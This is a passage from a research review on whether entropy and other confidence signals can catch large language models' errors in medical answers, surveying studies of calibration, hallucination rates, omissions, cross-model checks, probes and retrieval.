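Gao, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty estimation in diagnosis generation from large language models*, tested whether next-word probability can serve as the probability that a patient has a disease. They gave Mistral-7B and Llama 3 70B the vital signs and laboratory results of 660 hospital patients. For each patient, they asked whether sepsis, an abnormal heart rhythm or heart failure was present, and recorded the probability of "yes". The AUROC here is the chance that a patient with the disease gets a higher probability than a patient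 without it, so it doesn't measure the detection of wrong answers. It averaged 0.50, which is chance level, and 0.51 when the models were asked to state a percentage instead.

The models made these errors with low confidence, and their confidence was about the same for every patient. The probabilities of "yes" all fell between 0.323 and 0.337, an entropy of about 0.9 bits out of a possible 1. The patients' data did contain useful information, because a conventional classifier trained on the same measurements did better, as did one trained on the language models' internal activity.

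Gao and colleagues report that the language models did worse on the less common conditions. Their calibration was worse there because their probability estimates were nearly constant. Sepsis affected 43% of the patients, abnormal rhythms 16% and heart failure 11%, so a constant estimate of 0.33 would miss by 0.10, 0.17 and 0.22. Mistral's expected calibration errors were similar, at 0.07, 0.18 and 0.21. The models also overestimated the probability of the rarer conditions, whereas the sparse-knowledge explanation predicts that they would underestimate it.

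### Missing information and missing answers

A safe model should become less certain when the information it needs is missing. Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When Confidence Fails*, using 500 questions from Indian medical entrance exams. They first added warnings to the questions, the mildest saying that some details might be incomplete and the strongest that the information might be insufficient to make a diagnosis with certainty. Average stated confidence barely changed. GPT-4o's fell from 0.91 without a warning to 0.90 with the strongest one, and GPT-5's from 0.81 to 0.80.

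The researchers treat this as a failure to recognise uncertainty, but they hadn't removed anything from the questions. Accuracy was about the same with and without the warnings (GPT-4o's rose from 78% to 80%), so the models had little reason to lower their confidence. Without a warning, GPT-4o was already overconfident and gave wrong answers with high confidence on 18% of questions. GPT-5 did so on 3.4%, and it wasn't overconfident, since it was right 83% of the time.

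In their second test, Tahermazandarani and colleagues removed the right option and put "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer" in its place.

| Model | Chose "insufficient information" | Average stated confidence | Wrong with stated confidence above 0.8 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 38% | 0.86 | 43% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 37% | 0.87 | 42% |
| Mistral-7B | 24% | 1.00 | 76% |
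| GPT-5 | 19% | 0.69 | 19% |

GPT-5 chose a wrong option more often than GPT-4o, but it was confident in its choice much less often. Which model is safer depends on whether anyone uses the confidence score. A doctor who saw only the answers would get more wrong ones from GPT-5, but a system that discarded answers below 80% confidence would let through fewer than half as many wrong answers from GPT-5 as from GPT-4o.

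The replacement option, "insufficient information", also describes the problem poorly. A question can contain everything needed to work out the answer even when that answer isn't listed. A careful person would then want to write "none of these", which wasn't available, and might reasonably reject "insufficient information" as false. This may partly explain the low rates of abstention.

The researchers compared stated confidence with the probability of the chosen option for models whose probabilities were available. Mistral-7B's stated confidence averaged almost 100%, but the average probability of its chosen options was only 0.66, so entropy would have shown uncertainty that its stated confidence did not. GPT-4o's average probability was 0.88, slightly above its stated confidence. That average includes the 38% of questions on which it chose "insufficient information", so it can't show how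 concentrated the probabilities were on the wrong answers. LLaMA-3 had the largest gap between stated confidence and probability, but its figures are inconsistent because they include more confident wrong answers than total wrong answers. OpenAI doesn't provide these probabilities for GPT-5.

### Familiar patterns that lead to the wrong answer

Low entropy should be most misleading when a question strongly suggests a wrong answer. *Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning* describes 100 questions written to do this. In one, a patient takes a blood thinner, which normally raises the suspicion of bleeding in the brain, but this patient has no brain. GPT-4o still gave brain haemorrhage as a possibility. In another, about measuring blood pressure in a patient with amputated limbs, o1's answer was to use a special forehead cuff, which does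 not exist.

The researchers ran each question 15 times and calculated confidence scores from the answers' agreement and entropy. By both measures, the leading models of late 2024 were overconfident, and smaller models even more so. DeepSeek-R1 was the most accurate model, with 52% right, while five doctors averaged 66%.

The researchers looked separately at 20 questions that most of the doctors got wrong. DeepSeek-R1 was right in at least 11 of the 15 runs on nine of these questions, in at most four runs on eight, and in between on only three. Its answers to these hard questions were thus fairly consistent, but it was mostly wrong on nearly half of the questions it answered consistently.

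The way the researchers repeated the questions probably exaggerates the models' overconfidence. They set the temperature to zero where they could and varied only the patient's age, by up to ten days. With so little randomness, a model will give the same answer nearly every time, even if that answer is only slightly more probable than the others.

Missing knowledge is an unlikely cause of the errors because the questions required only widely taught facts. At least two of three doctors had to agree that a medical graduate could reasonably answer each question.

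### Why a good AUROC can hide dangerous errors

The AUROC measures how well entropy ranks answers across its whole range, but a safety check that accepts low-entropy answers depends on the low end. Suppose a model gets 900 questions right and 100 wrong. All 900 right answers and 20 of the wrong ones have zero entropy, and the other 80 wrong answers have higher entropy. The AUROC is 0.90, an excellent score, but no threshold can reject the 20 errors without also rejecting every right answer.

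The share of accepted answers that are wrong also depends on how hard the questions are, which the AUROC doesn't reflect. On the licensing exams, GPT-4o's best cut-off let through 79% of its right answers and 13% of its wrong ones. The table shows what would happen if those two rates stayed the same on harder questions.

| Questions the model answers correctly | Accepted answers that are wrong |
| --- | --- |
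| 89% (GPT-4o on the licensing exams) | 2% |
| 60% | 10% |
| 20% | 40% |

The AUROC would be 0.87 in every row. The last row is plausible for rare diseases, since models without extra tools ranked the right disease first in only 20–24% of cases in the rarest-disease collection that Nguyen and colleagues reviewed. If sparse knowledge also lowers the entropy of wrong answers, more than 13% of them would pass, making the result even worse.

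A good overall score can also come entirely from differences between groups of questions. Suppose a model answers 900 common questions with an entropy of 0.1 bits and gets 95% right, and answers 100 rare ones with an entropy of 1 bit and gets 40% right. Within each group, entropy can't separate right from wrong. The AUROC over all 1,000 questions is still 0.76, because the rare questions have both more entropy and more errors. An entropy filter would send every rare question to a doctor and miss all 45 errors on the common ones.

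### Entropy and rare knowledge

To test the sparse-knowledge explanation properly, researchers would need to sort medical questions by how often the relevant facts appear in the training text, then compare the entropy of the wrong answers in each group. Huang and colleagues did something similar with trivia, using page views to measure how well known each subject was. The medical studies described here are only partial substitutes for this test.

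Liang and colleagues report that high entropy often resulted from sparse training samples or ambiguous labels, though they give no statistic for the link. High-entropy answers also tended to be hard to find in their reference collection, which included the training questions. Both observations suggest that a model is usually less certain about material it has rarely seen.

They also sorted 92 low-entropy answers that had been marked wrong, 23 from VQA-RAD and 69 from SLAKE. About 14 weren't clear errors, because the question was ambiguous or the model had used a synonym such as "x-ray" for "xr". Of the remaining 78, about 34 involved position, mostly confusion between left and right, and 11 involved something absent from the training set. Missing training material therefore accounted for about one in seven of the real low-entropy errors. This may overstate its role, since that set was probably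 the one used for fine-tuning, and pretraining could have covered the same concepts.

The less common specialties in Testoni and Calixto's study are a poor proxy for rare knowledge. Most models scored higher in clinical psychology and occupational therapy than in cardiology, so a specialty with few practitioners needn't involve facts that rarely appear in training data. Excluding the suspect speech-language questions, GPT-4.1's average AUROC was 0.84 in the less common specialties and 0.79 in the common ones.

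One result in the licensing-exam study fits the sparse-knowledge explanation better. The AUROC of token probability was 0.71 for Phi-3-Mini and 0.73 for Llama 3.1 8B on the US questions, but 0.56 and 0.59 on questions from mainland China's exam. The researchers suggest that the smallest models did worse on the Chinese exam because their training text contained little Chinese. If so, scarce training text made these models' probabilities a poorer guide to their errors. But a model that reads Chinese badly may misunderstand the question as well as lack the medical knowledge to answer it, and an AUROC near 0.5 doesn't show whether its wrong answers had low entropy or its right answers had high entropy.

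## How often medical answers are hallucinated, and why

Published hallucination rates for medical answers range from zero to 82%. The rates vary partly because the models differ, but also because researchers set different tasks and count different errors as hallucinations. A model may have to recall a fact, summarise a record it is given, or respond to a question that contains a false detail. *Addressing benchmarking gaps in large language models for health and medicine* (2026) calls hallucination an umbrella term in medicine and divides it into seven kinds of error, including outdated facts, invented references, faulty reasoning and unsafe advice.

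The choice of questions can determine the hallucination rate. The test set in that paper includes 131 prompts kept because GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 hallucinated on all of them. A rate also doesn't show how serious each error is. Allaf and Ozcan (2026), in *Severity Stratification Changes What Hallucination Rates Mean*, audited five models on 100 orthodontics questions. They point out that an invented citation and an invented treatment protocol would lead a clinician to do very different things, although a plain count weights them equally.

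### Recall from memory

Kim and colleagues tested 11 models on seven tasks from Med-HALT, a benchmark built from medical exam questions in the United States, Spain, India and Taiwan, according to *Leveraging Generative AI and Large Language Models*. Three of the tasks test reasoning. The model has to assess a randomly suggested answer, detect that none of the listed options is right, or identify a nonsense question. The other four test recall of the biomedical literature, for example by asking for a paper's title from its PubMed number. The general-purpose models gave hallucination-free responses a median of 76.6% of the time, compared with 51.3% for the medical models.

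Nothing about a paper helps to predict its PubMed number. A model that invents one has a gap in its knowledge, but this is weak evidence that it would also invent a drug dose. A hallucination rate averaged over all seven tasks therefore doesn't estimate how often a doctor would get a false answer.

The gap of about 25 percentage points between the two groups doesn't isolate the effect of medical training either. In the paper's first version, the medical models were PMC-LLaMA, MedAlpaca and AlpaCare, all small models built on early versions of Llama. The general models they were compared with, o1-preview, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0, were newer and probably much larger. In the Spanish exam study, Gemma and its medical version differed by only two points. *MedVH*, however, reports that medical models hallucinated more than general ones on questions about images, even though they scored better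 on standard medical tasks. Medical training evidently doesn't guarantee fewer hallucinations, but it probably didn't cause the whole 25-point gap.

### Working from a patient's record

A model that summarises a record is given the facts, so gaps in its medical knowledge should matter less. Kim and colleagues gave five models 20 published case reports from Massachusetts General Hospital. Seven annotators with medical degrees or similar expertise marked the hallucinations in the models' responses to three tasks.

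| Model | Putting events in order | Interpreting laboratory results | Suggesting a diagnosis |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 24.6% | 18.7% | 22.0% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 5.0% | 12.3% | – |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 2.25% | 2.25% | 1.0% or 2.25% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.5% | 0.25% | 0% |
| o1 | 0.25% | 0.25% | 0% |

The figures are rough. The paper gives two different rates for Gemini 2.0 Flash on diagnosis, and it wrongly describes diagnosis as the task with the fewest hallucinations for every model, when GPT-4o is an exception. The annotators also counted some omissions as hallucinations, such as when GPT-4o's timeline left out a gastric bypass that was important for the diagnosis.

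Hallucination rates for summaries depend heavily on whether sentences or whole summaries are counted. *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to classify errors in summaries of consultations. The software vendor Respan, in *clinical AI hallucination*, gives the measured rates as 1.47% for hallucinations and 3.45% for omissions, and reports that 44% of the hallucinations were major. NeuronFeed's *new benchmark reveals AI models hallucinate* reports hallucinations in 45% of clinical-trial summaries, from models including Claude Sonnet 4.6. The two hallucination rates could be consistent, because if 1.47% of sentences contain a hallucination, about 45% of 40-sentence summaries will contain at least one.

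Yesil Science's *Hospital AI Tool Hallucinates Twelve Percent of Time* (2026) summarises an August 2026 preprint by Bodanki, Capone and colleagues. The researchers evaluated Epic IP Insights, a summarising tool built into the patient-record software of seven hospitals. They split 671 summaries into 40,452 separate facts, and an automatic detector flagged 11.79% of the facts as hallucinated, or about seven per summary. They had checked the detector against doctors on only five other summaries, where the detector and the doctors disagreed on nine of 295 facts. If all nine were false alarms and the detector made them at the same rate in the 671 summaries, the true hallucination rate would be about 9%.

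On average, the tool drew on 5.8% of the available notes. Hospital notes repeat each other a great deal, so this doesn't mean it missed 94% of the information, but it could still have missed a lot.

When the researchers generated summaries a second time, only 37.9% of the pairs had the same meaning. Most of the individual errors could still be quite stable, unlike confabulations, which vary from run to run. A summary contains about 60 facts, and if each one independently had a 98.4% chance of reappearing, only 38% of whole summaries would match.

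Pilot studies give different impressions of how safe such summaries are. At Stanford, 11 hospital doctors received AI drafts for 384 discharges over ten weeks. Hughes of TechTarget reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the drafts. According to the medical reference service epocrates, the researchers concluded that the safety risk was minimal. The doctors gave safety feedback on only 100 summaries, and their main concern was missing details. At NYU Langone, residents edited AI drafts less than summaries written by physicians, but the senior doctors who reviewed them found more inaccuracies in the AI drafts (Becker's Hospital Review's *How NYU Langone is combating 'automation bias'*). That suggests people may trust polished text even when they see no measure of confidence.

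### False details planted in the question

The highest hallucination rates come from tests whose questions contain a falsehood. For *Multi-model assurance analysis* (2025), Omar, Sorin and colleagues wrote 300 short case descriptions, each with one invented detail, such as a laboratory test called "serum neurostatin" or a symptom called "cardiac spiral sign". Six models accepted and elaborated on the invented detail in 50–82% of cases, according to HealthDay's *AI chatbots easily misled by fake medical info*. The average fell from 66% to 44% when the researchers added a caution to the prompt, and the rate for GPT-4o, the best performer overall, fell from 53% to 23%.

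These rates apply only when the question contains a false detail. If one question in 100 contained an invented term, a 66% acceptance rate would add hallucinations to 0.66% of all answers.

An invented term is the extreme case of sparse knowledge, since it should appear nowhere in the training text, but the models wrote about it anyway. The caution in the prompt contained no medical facts, but it removed a third of the errors, and more than half of GPT-4o's. So the models could often detect the problem but answered as if the term were real unless the prompt warned them. A cautious model might also start to reject real but obscure tests. The experiment couldn't measure this, because every case contained an invented term.

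Mount Sinai's *AI Chatbots Can Run With Medical Misinformation, Study Finds* describes such answers as confident, which seems to refer to their tone. Changing the temperature made no significant difference to the rate, but this doesn't show that the model's probabilities were sharply concentrated. A lower temperature would raise a 70% chance of accepting the detail to nearly 100% on some questions and reduce a 30% chance to nearly 0% on others, so the average could stay the same.

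A larger follow-up appeared in *The Lancet Digital Health* in February 2026. Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?* reports that it used more than a million prompts and nine models, while HealthExec's *Large-language AI models aren't immune to medical misinformation* reports 3.4 million prompts and 20 models. The prompts drew on real discharge summaries with one false recommendation added to each, health myths from Reddit, and 300 short scenarios written by physicians. The researchers also varied the wording from neutral to emotionally charged. One altered summary advised patients with bleeding from an inflamed oesophagus to drink cold milk, and several models accepted this as ordinary guidance. Eyal Klang, one of the senior researchers, concluded that the way a claim is written affects the models more than whether it is correct.

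The milk example differs from the invented terms because a model could have recognised the advice as bad from what it had learned. To find out if the model lacked that knowledge or had it and accepted the advice anyway, a tester would have to ask it separately whether cold milk treats such bleeding. *MHB* (Lu, Liu and colleagues) also plants errors in real medical data, so it would need the same check before anyone could use it to identify the causes of a model's wrong answers.

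### Severe harm and missing advice

An answer can also endanger a patient without containing anything false. In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) built a test from 100 questions that primary-care doctors had sent to specialists at Stanford, with details altered to protect the patients. For each case, three physicians rated a long list of possible actions from 1 (severely harmful) to 9 (severely harmful to omit). Recommending an action rated 3 or lower is an error of commission, and leaving out one rated 7 or higher is an error of omission. An error counts as severe only if all three physicians rated it severe.

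In the mid-2026 version of their paper, Wu and colleagues report results for 20 recent models and four clinical tools that search medical sources before answering. Severe errors occurred in 2.9–24.6% of cases, depending on the model, and more than 80% of these errors were omissions. The clinical tools had the lowest rates of severe error. A hypothetical doctor who did nothing would have made a severe error in 37% of cases, so every model was safer than inaction.

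If omissions make up 80% of each model's severe errors, the worst model would recommend something severely harmful in about 5% of cases and the best in well under 1%. Even these recommendations are not necessarily hallucinations, because a model can state every fact correctly and still choose the wrong drug.

The test is strict about omissions. The AI grader often marks an action as missing if the answer only implies it. Many omissions involve counselling and follow-up, which a model may not treat as part of the question. The grader agrees with physicians about as well as physicians agree with each other, so the strictness comes mainly from requiring answers to cover a complete consultation.

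*IatroBench* (2026) also found higher scores for harm from omission than from commission across six models. Average omission scores ranged from 0.79 to 2.28, while no model averaged more than 0.61 for commission. One of Anthropic's Opus models did the scoring, and an Opus model also had the lowest omission score, so the ranking is less trustworthy than the overall imbalance. Studies of patients' questions have counted unsafe answers instead of missing actions. *No-Harm-Jury* (2026) cites Draelos and colleagues, who found that 5–13% of four models' responses to 222 such questions were unsafe.

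Entropy is of little use for detecting omissions, because a fluent answer that leaves out an urgent test can have low entropy throughout. Repeated sampling would help only if some of the samples mentioned the test.

Sparse knowledge could still be a cause, because a model that has never learned about a complication won't suggest checking for it. The success of the clinical search tools fits this explanation, although they probably also have carefully written instructions. But general models did better when the prompt included an example that encouraged complete answers, so they must already have been able to produce some of the missing recommendations.

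Wu and colleagues also ran a randomised study in which 101 physicians worked on the same cases. Access to GPT-5.4 improved the physicians' plans, but they still scored below the best models working alone. They often left out appropriate recommendations that GPT-5.4 had given them, so excessive trust was evidently not the main problem.

### The case for faulty reasoning

The main objection to the sparse-knowledge explanation also comes from Kim and colleagues. In their study, physicians traced 64–72% of residual hallucinations (those left after efforts to reduce them) to faulty reasoning about causes or timing rather than missing knowledge. If this holds generally, filling gaps in a model's medical knowledge would prevent only a minority of its errors.

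Some of the paper's other results support the objection. Adding "Let's think step by step" to the prompt reduced hallucinations fairly consistently, though the phrase contains no medical facts. Internet search, which supplies facts, greatly helped Gemini 2.0 Thinking but did much less for DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini. *Evaluating DeepSeek in Real-World Clinical Scenarios on Performance and Safeguards* (2026) similarly found that the reasoning versions of DeepSeek and GPT-4o beat their general-purpose counterparts at diagnosis and at analysing medical records. However, writing out steps can help a model recall a fact it would otherwise miss, so these improvements don't come purely from better logic.

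The poor results of medical models are weaker evidence that medical knowledge isn't what prevents hallucinations. A large general model may well have been trained on more medical text than a small medical one. The general models probably have both more medical knowledge and better reasoning, so the comparison can't separate the effects of the two.

Several models failed at temporal reasoning in a case about a patient with a cough. The patient was taking enalapril, a blood-pressure drug that often causes coughing, but the cough had started before the drug. HLTH (2026) reports that every model tested in September 2025 attributed the cough to enalapril. *clinical AI cough test exposes timeline reasoning failures* reports that some recommended stopping the drug, so a patient who followed the advice could have given up a necessary treatment while the real cause went unaddressed.

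None of the models lacked the relevant medical knowledge, because the side effect is standard textbook material and the dates were in the question. But training text may still be responsible, because it links enalapril to coughing so often that the association may have outweighed the dates, as happens in knowledge overshadowing. Both accounts of the test list bias from training data or the dominance of a familiar pattern among the likely causes. This kind of error supports the idea that common associations produce wrong answers, but not that the problem begins with a missing fact.

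### How the physicians assigned causes

According to the first version of Kim and colleagues' paper, the annotators marked each hallucination in the 20 case reports and chose its type from a list that included unsupported conditions, medications, procedures and times. These types describe what is wrong with a sentence but don't explain why the model wrote it.

The tasks also make timing errors more likely. The event-ordering task is entirely about time, and in both this task and the laboratory one, the case report supplies most of the necessary facts, so gaps in a model's knowledge rarely show. The memory tasks in Med-HALT expose such gaps much more often, and reviewers auditing invented PubMed numbers would presumably have attributed nearly all of them to missing knowledge.

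The annotators often disagreed about the type of hallucination. Their agreement was 0.27 on a scale from 0 to 1, roughly what two people would get if each marked seven errors and only three matched. For the timeline that left out the gastric bypass, one annotator marked the missing operation, another marked the neglected dates of two clinic visits, and a third marked misplaced findings. If the 64–72% figure rests on annotation of this kind, it shows that many errors look like failures of reasoning, but it doesn't establish that the models had the necessary knowledge.

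Faulty reasoning can also account for a growing share of errors simply because models' knowledge improves faster than their reasoning. Suppose a weak model makes 60 errors from missing knowledge and 40 from faulty reasoning, and a better one makes 12 and 30. The share from faulty reasoning rises from 40% to 71%, even though the better model makes fewer reasoning errors. The comparison of language models with physicians found a similar shift between older models and stronger ones.

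### Can a reasoning failure hide a knowledge gap?

A gap in a model's medical knowledge can look like a failure of reasoning. Some cancer drugs that act on the immune system can inflame the bowel months after the last dose. Suppose a model rules out such a drug as the cause of a patient's diarrhoea because the patient stopped taking it in March and the diarrhoea began in July. A physician could reasonably call this a failure of temporal reasoning. But if the model had never learned about the delay, it reasoned correctly from incomplete knowledge.

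Conversely, a model may get a fact wrong even though it would have answered correctly if asked plainly, as in the experiments by Simhi and colleagues. An annotator who saw only the false statement would probably attribute the error to missing knowledge.

Testers can separate the two causes by asking the model about the fact on its own, in several wordings. The annotation Kim and colleagues describe doesn't include this step, so some of the 64–72% could be knowledge gaps. Most probably aren't, because many of the tasks only required the model to read the record correctly.

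### Rare specialties in the sample

The audit may also have contained too few questions about rare specialties to count against the sparse-knowledge explanation. Most of the 20 cases came from general clinical medicine, cancer and blood diseases, and lung and intensive care. The cases were published between 2000 and 2018 in *The New England Journal of Medicine*, one of the most widely read medical journals, so the models may have been trained on them or on discussions of them.

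An overall percentage can hide a very different pattern in a small group. Suppose researchers collect 1,000 errors, 950 on common topics and 50 on rare ones. If missing knowledge causes 25% of the errors on common topics and 80% of those on rare topics, it causes only about 28% of all the errors. The researchers would then report that about 72% of errors had other causes.

This only makes the reply possible. Kim and colleagues mention parts of women's health as fields with little training data, but they don't give separate causes for errors there. The evidence on rare diseases is also mixed, since models can often describe a disease they fail to recognise in a patient. So even on rare topics, some errors that seem to come from missing knowledge are failures to use knowledge the model has.

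### What users report

Kim and colleagues also surveyed people who use these models at work. They report that 91.8% had encountered medical hallucinations and 84.7% thought these could harm patients. Only 23 of the 75 participants were physicians, though they call it a survey of clinicians. Another 29 were medical researchers, and most of the rest were data scientists or engineers. Seventy participants completed the survey between September and December 2024.

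Neither percentage can be a share of 70 people. In the paper's first version, 59 people rated the impact of hallucinations on a five-point scale, and 50 of them (84.7%) chose something above "no impact". Of those 50, 22 chose "low" and only seven chose "high" or "very high". If the 84.7% comes from this question, it is a much weaker finding than it appears. The first version also gives 37 as the number of people who had encountered hallucinations, which would be 53% of 70.

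The participants most often blamed insufficient training data and biased training data, with 31 mentions each. This agrees with the sparse-knowledge explanation and not with the physicians' audit, but it is poor evidence about causes because users can't see why a model made an error. Fifty-one participants said they checked suspect answers against other sources, which may explain why most of those who rated the impact of errors called it moderate or lower.

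### How far the older rates still apply

A hallucination rate can become outdated within months. When putting events in order, GPT-4o hallucinated about 100 times as often as o1, although OpenAI released both in 2024. Llama 2 70B, the best model in the original Med-HALT tests of 2023, judged suggested answers correctly only 42% of the time. A recent paper can also report results for older models. The comparison of DeepSeek's models appeared in November 2026, when DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o were both well over a year old.

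The NOHARM results are more recent and include automated tests from May and June 2026, but they also predate the models released in the second half of the year. They measure severe errors in advice, so they can't update the older rates for recall, record summaries or planted details. GPT-4o's 53% on invented terms and the medians of 76.6% and 51.3%, for example, shouldn't be taken as estimates for current models.

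Omissions will probably still predominate after these rates are out of date. Wu and colleagues found this pattern across models of very different quality, and *IatroBench* found it with a different set of cases. The split between reasoning and knowledge errors is less likely to hold for other models, because it depends on what a model has learned and on which errors better prompting or training has already removed.

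## Ways to catch a confident error

Suppose a medical model gives 1,000 answers, 100 of them wrong, and 25 of the wrong ones have low entropy. A hospital sends the 300 answers with the highest entropy to a doctor, who corrects the other 75 errors. Of the 700 unreviewed answers, 25 (3.6%) are wrong. Reviewing another 200 wouldn't lower that share if the 25 errors have the same entropy as the right answers around them.

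The share grows in a specialty where more of the errors are confident. The table assumes 1,000 answers and 300 reviews in every row.

| | Wrong answers | Wrong answers with low entropy | Share of passed answers that are wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All questions | 100 | 25 | 3.6% |
| A specialty with more confident errors | 100 | 60 | 8.6% |
| A specialty that also has more errors overall | 300 | 180 | 25.7% |

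In real systems, the share of errors that entropy misses varies widely. *When Confidence Takes the Wrong Path* (2026) found that the share of wrong answers on which all of a system's samples agreed ranged from 8% on a set of clinical questions to 55% on questions that combine facts from several Wikipedia articles. Extra sampling didn't solve the problem. After 20 samples, one system still showed no disagreement on 68% of its errors on the Wikipedia questions. Wang and colleagues, whose system made the unanimous pneumonia diagnosis, also tested it on MedXpertQA, a set of expert-level medical questions. The first eight samples agreed on 29% of them, and 79% of those unanimous answers were wrong.

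Confident errors may make up a larger share of newer models' mistakes. In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, Althoubi (2026) changed only whether models' reasoning mode was on or off. In all ten comparisons, two wrong answers to the same question were more likely to match with reasoning on. Kim, Gal and colleagues add that as models learn to say "I don't know", most of their remaining errors are confident ones.

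### Asking another model

A different model may not repeat the same mistake. Tan and colleagues looked at trivia and school science questions on which Qwen2.5-14B gave the same wrong answer every time. Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of them.

They used this to build a detector. A checking model reads the question and the answer, and a small classifier, trained on answers marked right or wrong, turns its internal activity into a suspicion score. Another classifier does the same with the answering model's activity. The detector then combines the scores:

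score = (1 − λ) × answering model's score + λ × checking model's score

The researchers chose λ, a number between 0 and 1, using a separate set of questions. For Llama-3.1-8B's self-consistent errors in school science, adding the checking model raised the AUROC from 0.79 to 0.87. When the researchers trained the classifiers only on trivia, it rose from 0.73 to 0.83. Semantic entropy scored 0.46 on the same errors.

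Much of the improvement may come from using a checking model that knows more. For Qwen2.5-7B's answers, the AUROC was 0.825 without a checking model, 0.84–0.85 with one of 3 billion parameters and 0.88 with Llama-3.1-70B. A hospital that can run the larger model might do better to have it answer the questions itself. But Llama-3.1-70B's internal activity alone gave an AUROC of 0.87, so an open model might be able to check a commercial chatbot whose internal activity is hidden, though Tan and colleagues didn't test this.

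Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, describe a check that needs no training. The checking model reads the answer and computes how probable it would have found each of the T tokens:

perplexity = exp(−(1/T) Σ log p_t)

Here p_t is the checking model's probability for token t. The perplexity is 2 if every token has a probability of 0.5, and it rises as the answer becomes less probable. On MMLU, this perplexity separated right from wrong answers with an average AUROC of 0.73, compared with 0.59 for the answering model's own entropy. But when Qwen2.5-7B checked Llama-3-8B's answers to trivia questions with background text, perplexity did worse than Llama's own entropy, with an AUROC of 0.77 compared with 0.86.

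This perplexity check could backfire on rare diseases. Suppose the checking model gives ordinary pneumonia a probability of 0.9 and Legionnaires' disease 0.05, and the patient has Legionnaires' disease. If each diagnosis were a single token, the wrong one would have a perplexity of 1.1 and the right one 20, so the check would pass the error and flag the correct answer.

Models also share some of their confident errors. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026), 53 graduate students each sampled 50 answers per question from OpenAI models on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard four-option science questions. GPT-4.1 gave the same answer at least 80% of the time in 77% of cases, and its most frequent answer was wrong in 48% of those. In a smaller comparison with Claude models, the less powerful GPT and Claude models chose the same wrong options more often than expected by chance.

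If a common association in medical text causes an error, other models trained on similar text will probably make it too. For example, several models wrongly gave enalapril as the cause of a patient's cough, so comparing their answers would have confirmed the error. The 9.6% overlap comes from one pair of models on general questions and may underestimate the overlap for errors of this kind.

### Reading the model's internal activity

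A linear probe is a simple classifier that looks for signs of an error in a model's internal activity:

probability that the answer is right = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · h + b)))

Here h is a list of numbers that the model computes at one point as it reads the text, and w and b are learned in training. In *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026) tested such probes on four open models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. They paired each of 500 MedQA questions with its right answer and one wrong one, and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 rewrite every pair in textbook, patient, clinical note and casual styles. They then asked each model whether each answer was medically correct, and applied the probe to the h computed just before the model replied.

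Probes trained on the textbook style had an average AUROC of 0.775 on new questions in that style. This figure is slightly inflated because the researchers used the test questions to choose which layer of the model to read. The table shows how far the AUROC fell on other material.

| Test material | Average fall in AUROC |
| --- | --- |
| Specialties left out of the training data | 0.03 |
| The other three writing styles | 0.10 |
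| Medical questions from MMLU | 0.12 |
| MedMCQA, from Indian medical entrance exams | 0.21 |

A probe trained on some specialties works nearly as well on others, but it can fail on a different exam. On MedMCQA, the AUROC was between 0.52 and 0.60, and rewriting the questions in MedQA's style made no difference. Clinical notes were the hardest style for all four models, which matters because hospital records are written in a similar style. On 84 questions written by real patients, the probes scored 0.70 and 0.68 for the two larger models but only 0.61 and 0.54 for the smaller ones.

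The probes beat token entropy by 0.13 to 0.31, but the comparison looks unfair. The task was to tell right answers from wrong ones that the researchers had supplied, while the entropy seems to come from the model's reply about each answer. A model that confidently answered "yes" to every right answer and "no" to every wrong one would have low entropy on both, so entropy would have an AUROC of 0.5 even though the model made no mistakes. The probability of "yes" is a fairer comparison. It did about as well as the probe for the two larger models and was 0.04–0.05 behind for the smaller ones.

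The study also doesn't isolate errors that a model would itself make confidently, which may be harder for a probe to detect. In Tan and colleagues' experiments on school science, a classifier trained on Llama-3.1-8B's own activity detected inconsistent errors with an AUROC of 0.92 and self-consistent ones with an AUROC of 0.79. That is still far better than semantic entropy, so the model's activity contains some evidence of errors that comparing its repeated answers doesn't reveal.

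### What retrieved documents do to confidence

Retrieval gives a model documents to read before it answers, which could supply a fact it never learned. Retrieval can also make the model more confident in a wrong answer. Ozaki, Kato and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Impact of Confidence in Retrieval Augmented Generation*, gave nine open models 2,206 MedMCQA questions with different documents. The table shows results for two of the models, with the documents placed before the question.

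| Model and documents | Accuracy | Average probability of the chosen option when right | Average probability of the chosen option when wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Phi-3.5, none | 52% | 0.62 | 0.51 |
| Phi-3.5, an explanation of the right answer | 86% | 0.98 | 0.84 |
| Phi-3.5, three irrelevant documents | 52% | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, none | 49% | 0.67 | 0.55 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, an explanation of the right answer | 89% | 0.84 | 0.56 |
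| Qwen2.5-14B, three irrelevant documents | 47% | 0.65 | 0.54 |

Ozaki and colleagues conclude that both models can distinguish relevant documents from irrelevant ones. The figures support this for Qwen2.5-14B, whose confidence rose only when the document helped. Phi-3.5 became much more confident when given irrelevant documents, although its accuracy didn't change. A failed search could therefore turn a low-confidence wrong answer into a confident one, and searches seem more likely to fail on rare diseases because there is less to find.

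*Fact or Guesswork?* also tested retrieval on its true-or-false medical statements, some of which involve rare terms. With a standard keyword search, GPT-4o's accuracy rose by nearly 12 percentage points to 96.5%. The accuracy of Qwen2.5-0.5B, the smallest model, fell by 21.5 points to 34.5% because it began to accept most of the false statements. The gains are probably much larger than a hospital would see, because the researchers made the statements from a list of facts and then let the models search that list. Every true statement therefore had a nearly identical sentence in the list.

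### Searching only when entropy is high

Searching takes time, so some systems search only when the model seems uncertain. *Look Before You Leap* (Das and Roy, 2026) describes a small controller that uses the entropy of the next token, among other signals, to decide whether to search. The decision takes about 12 milliseconds and a search about 450, so skipping unnecessary searches makes the system considerably faster.

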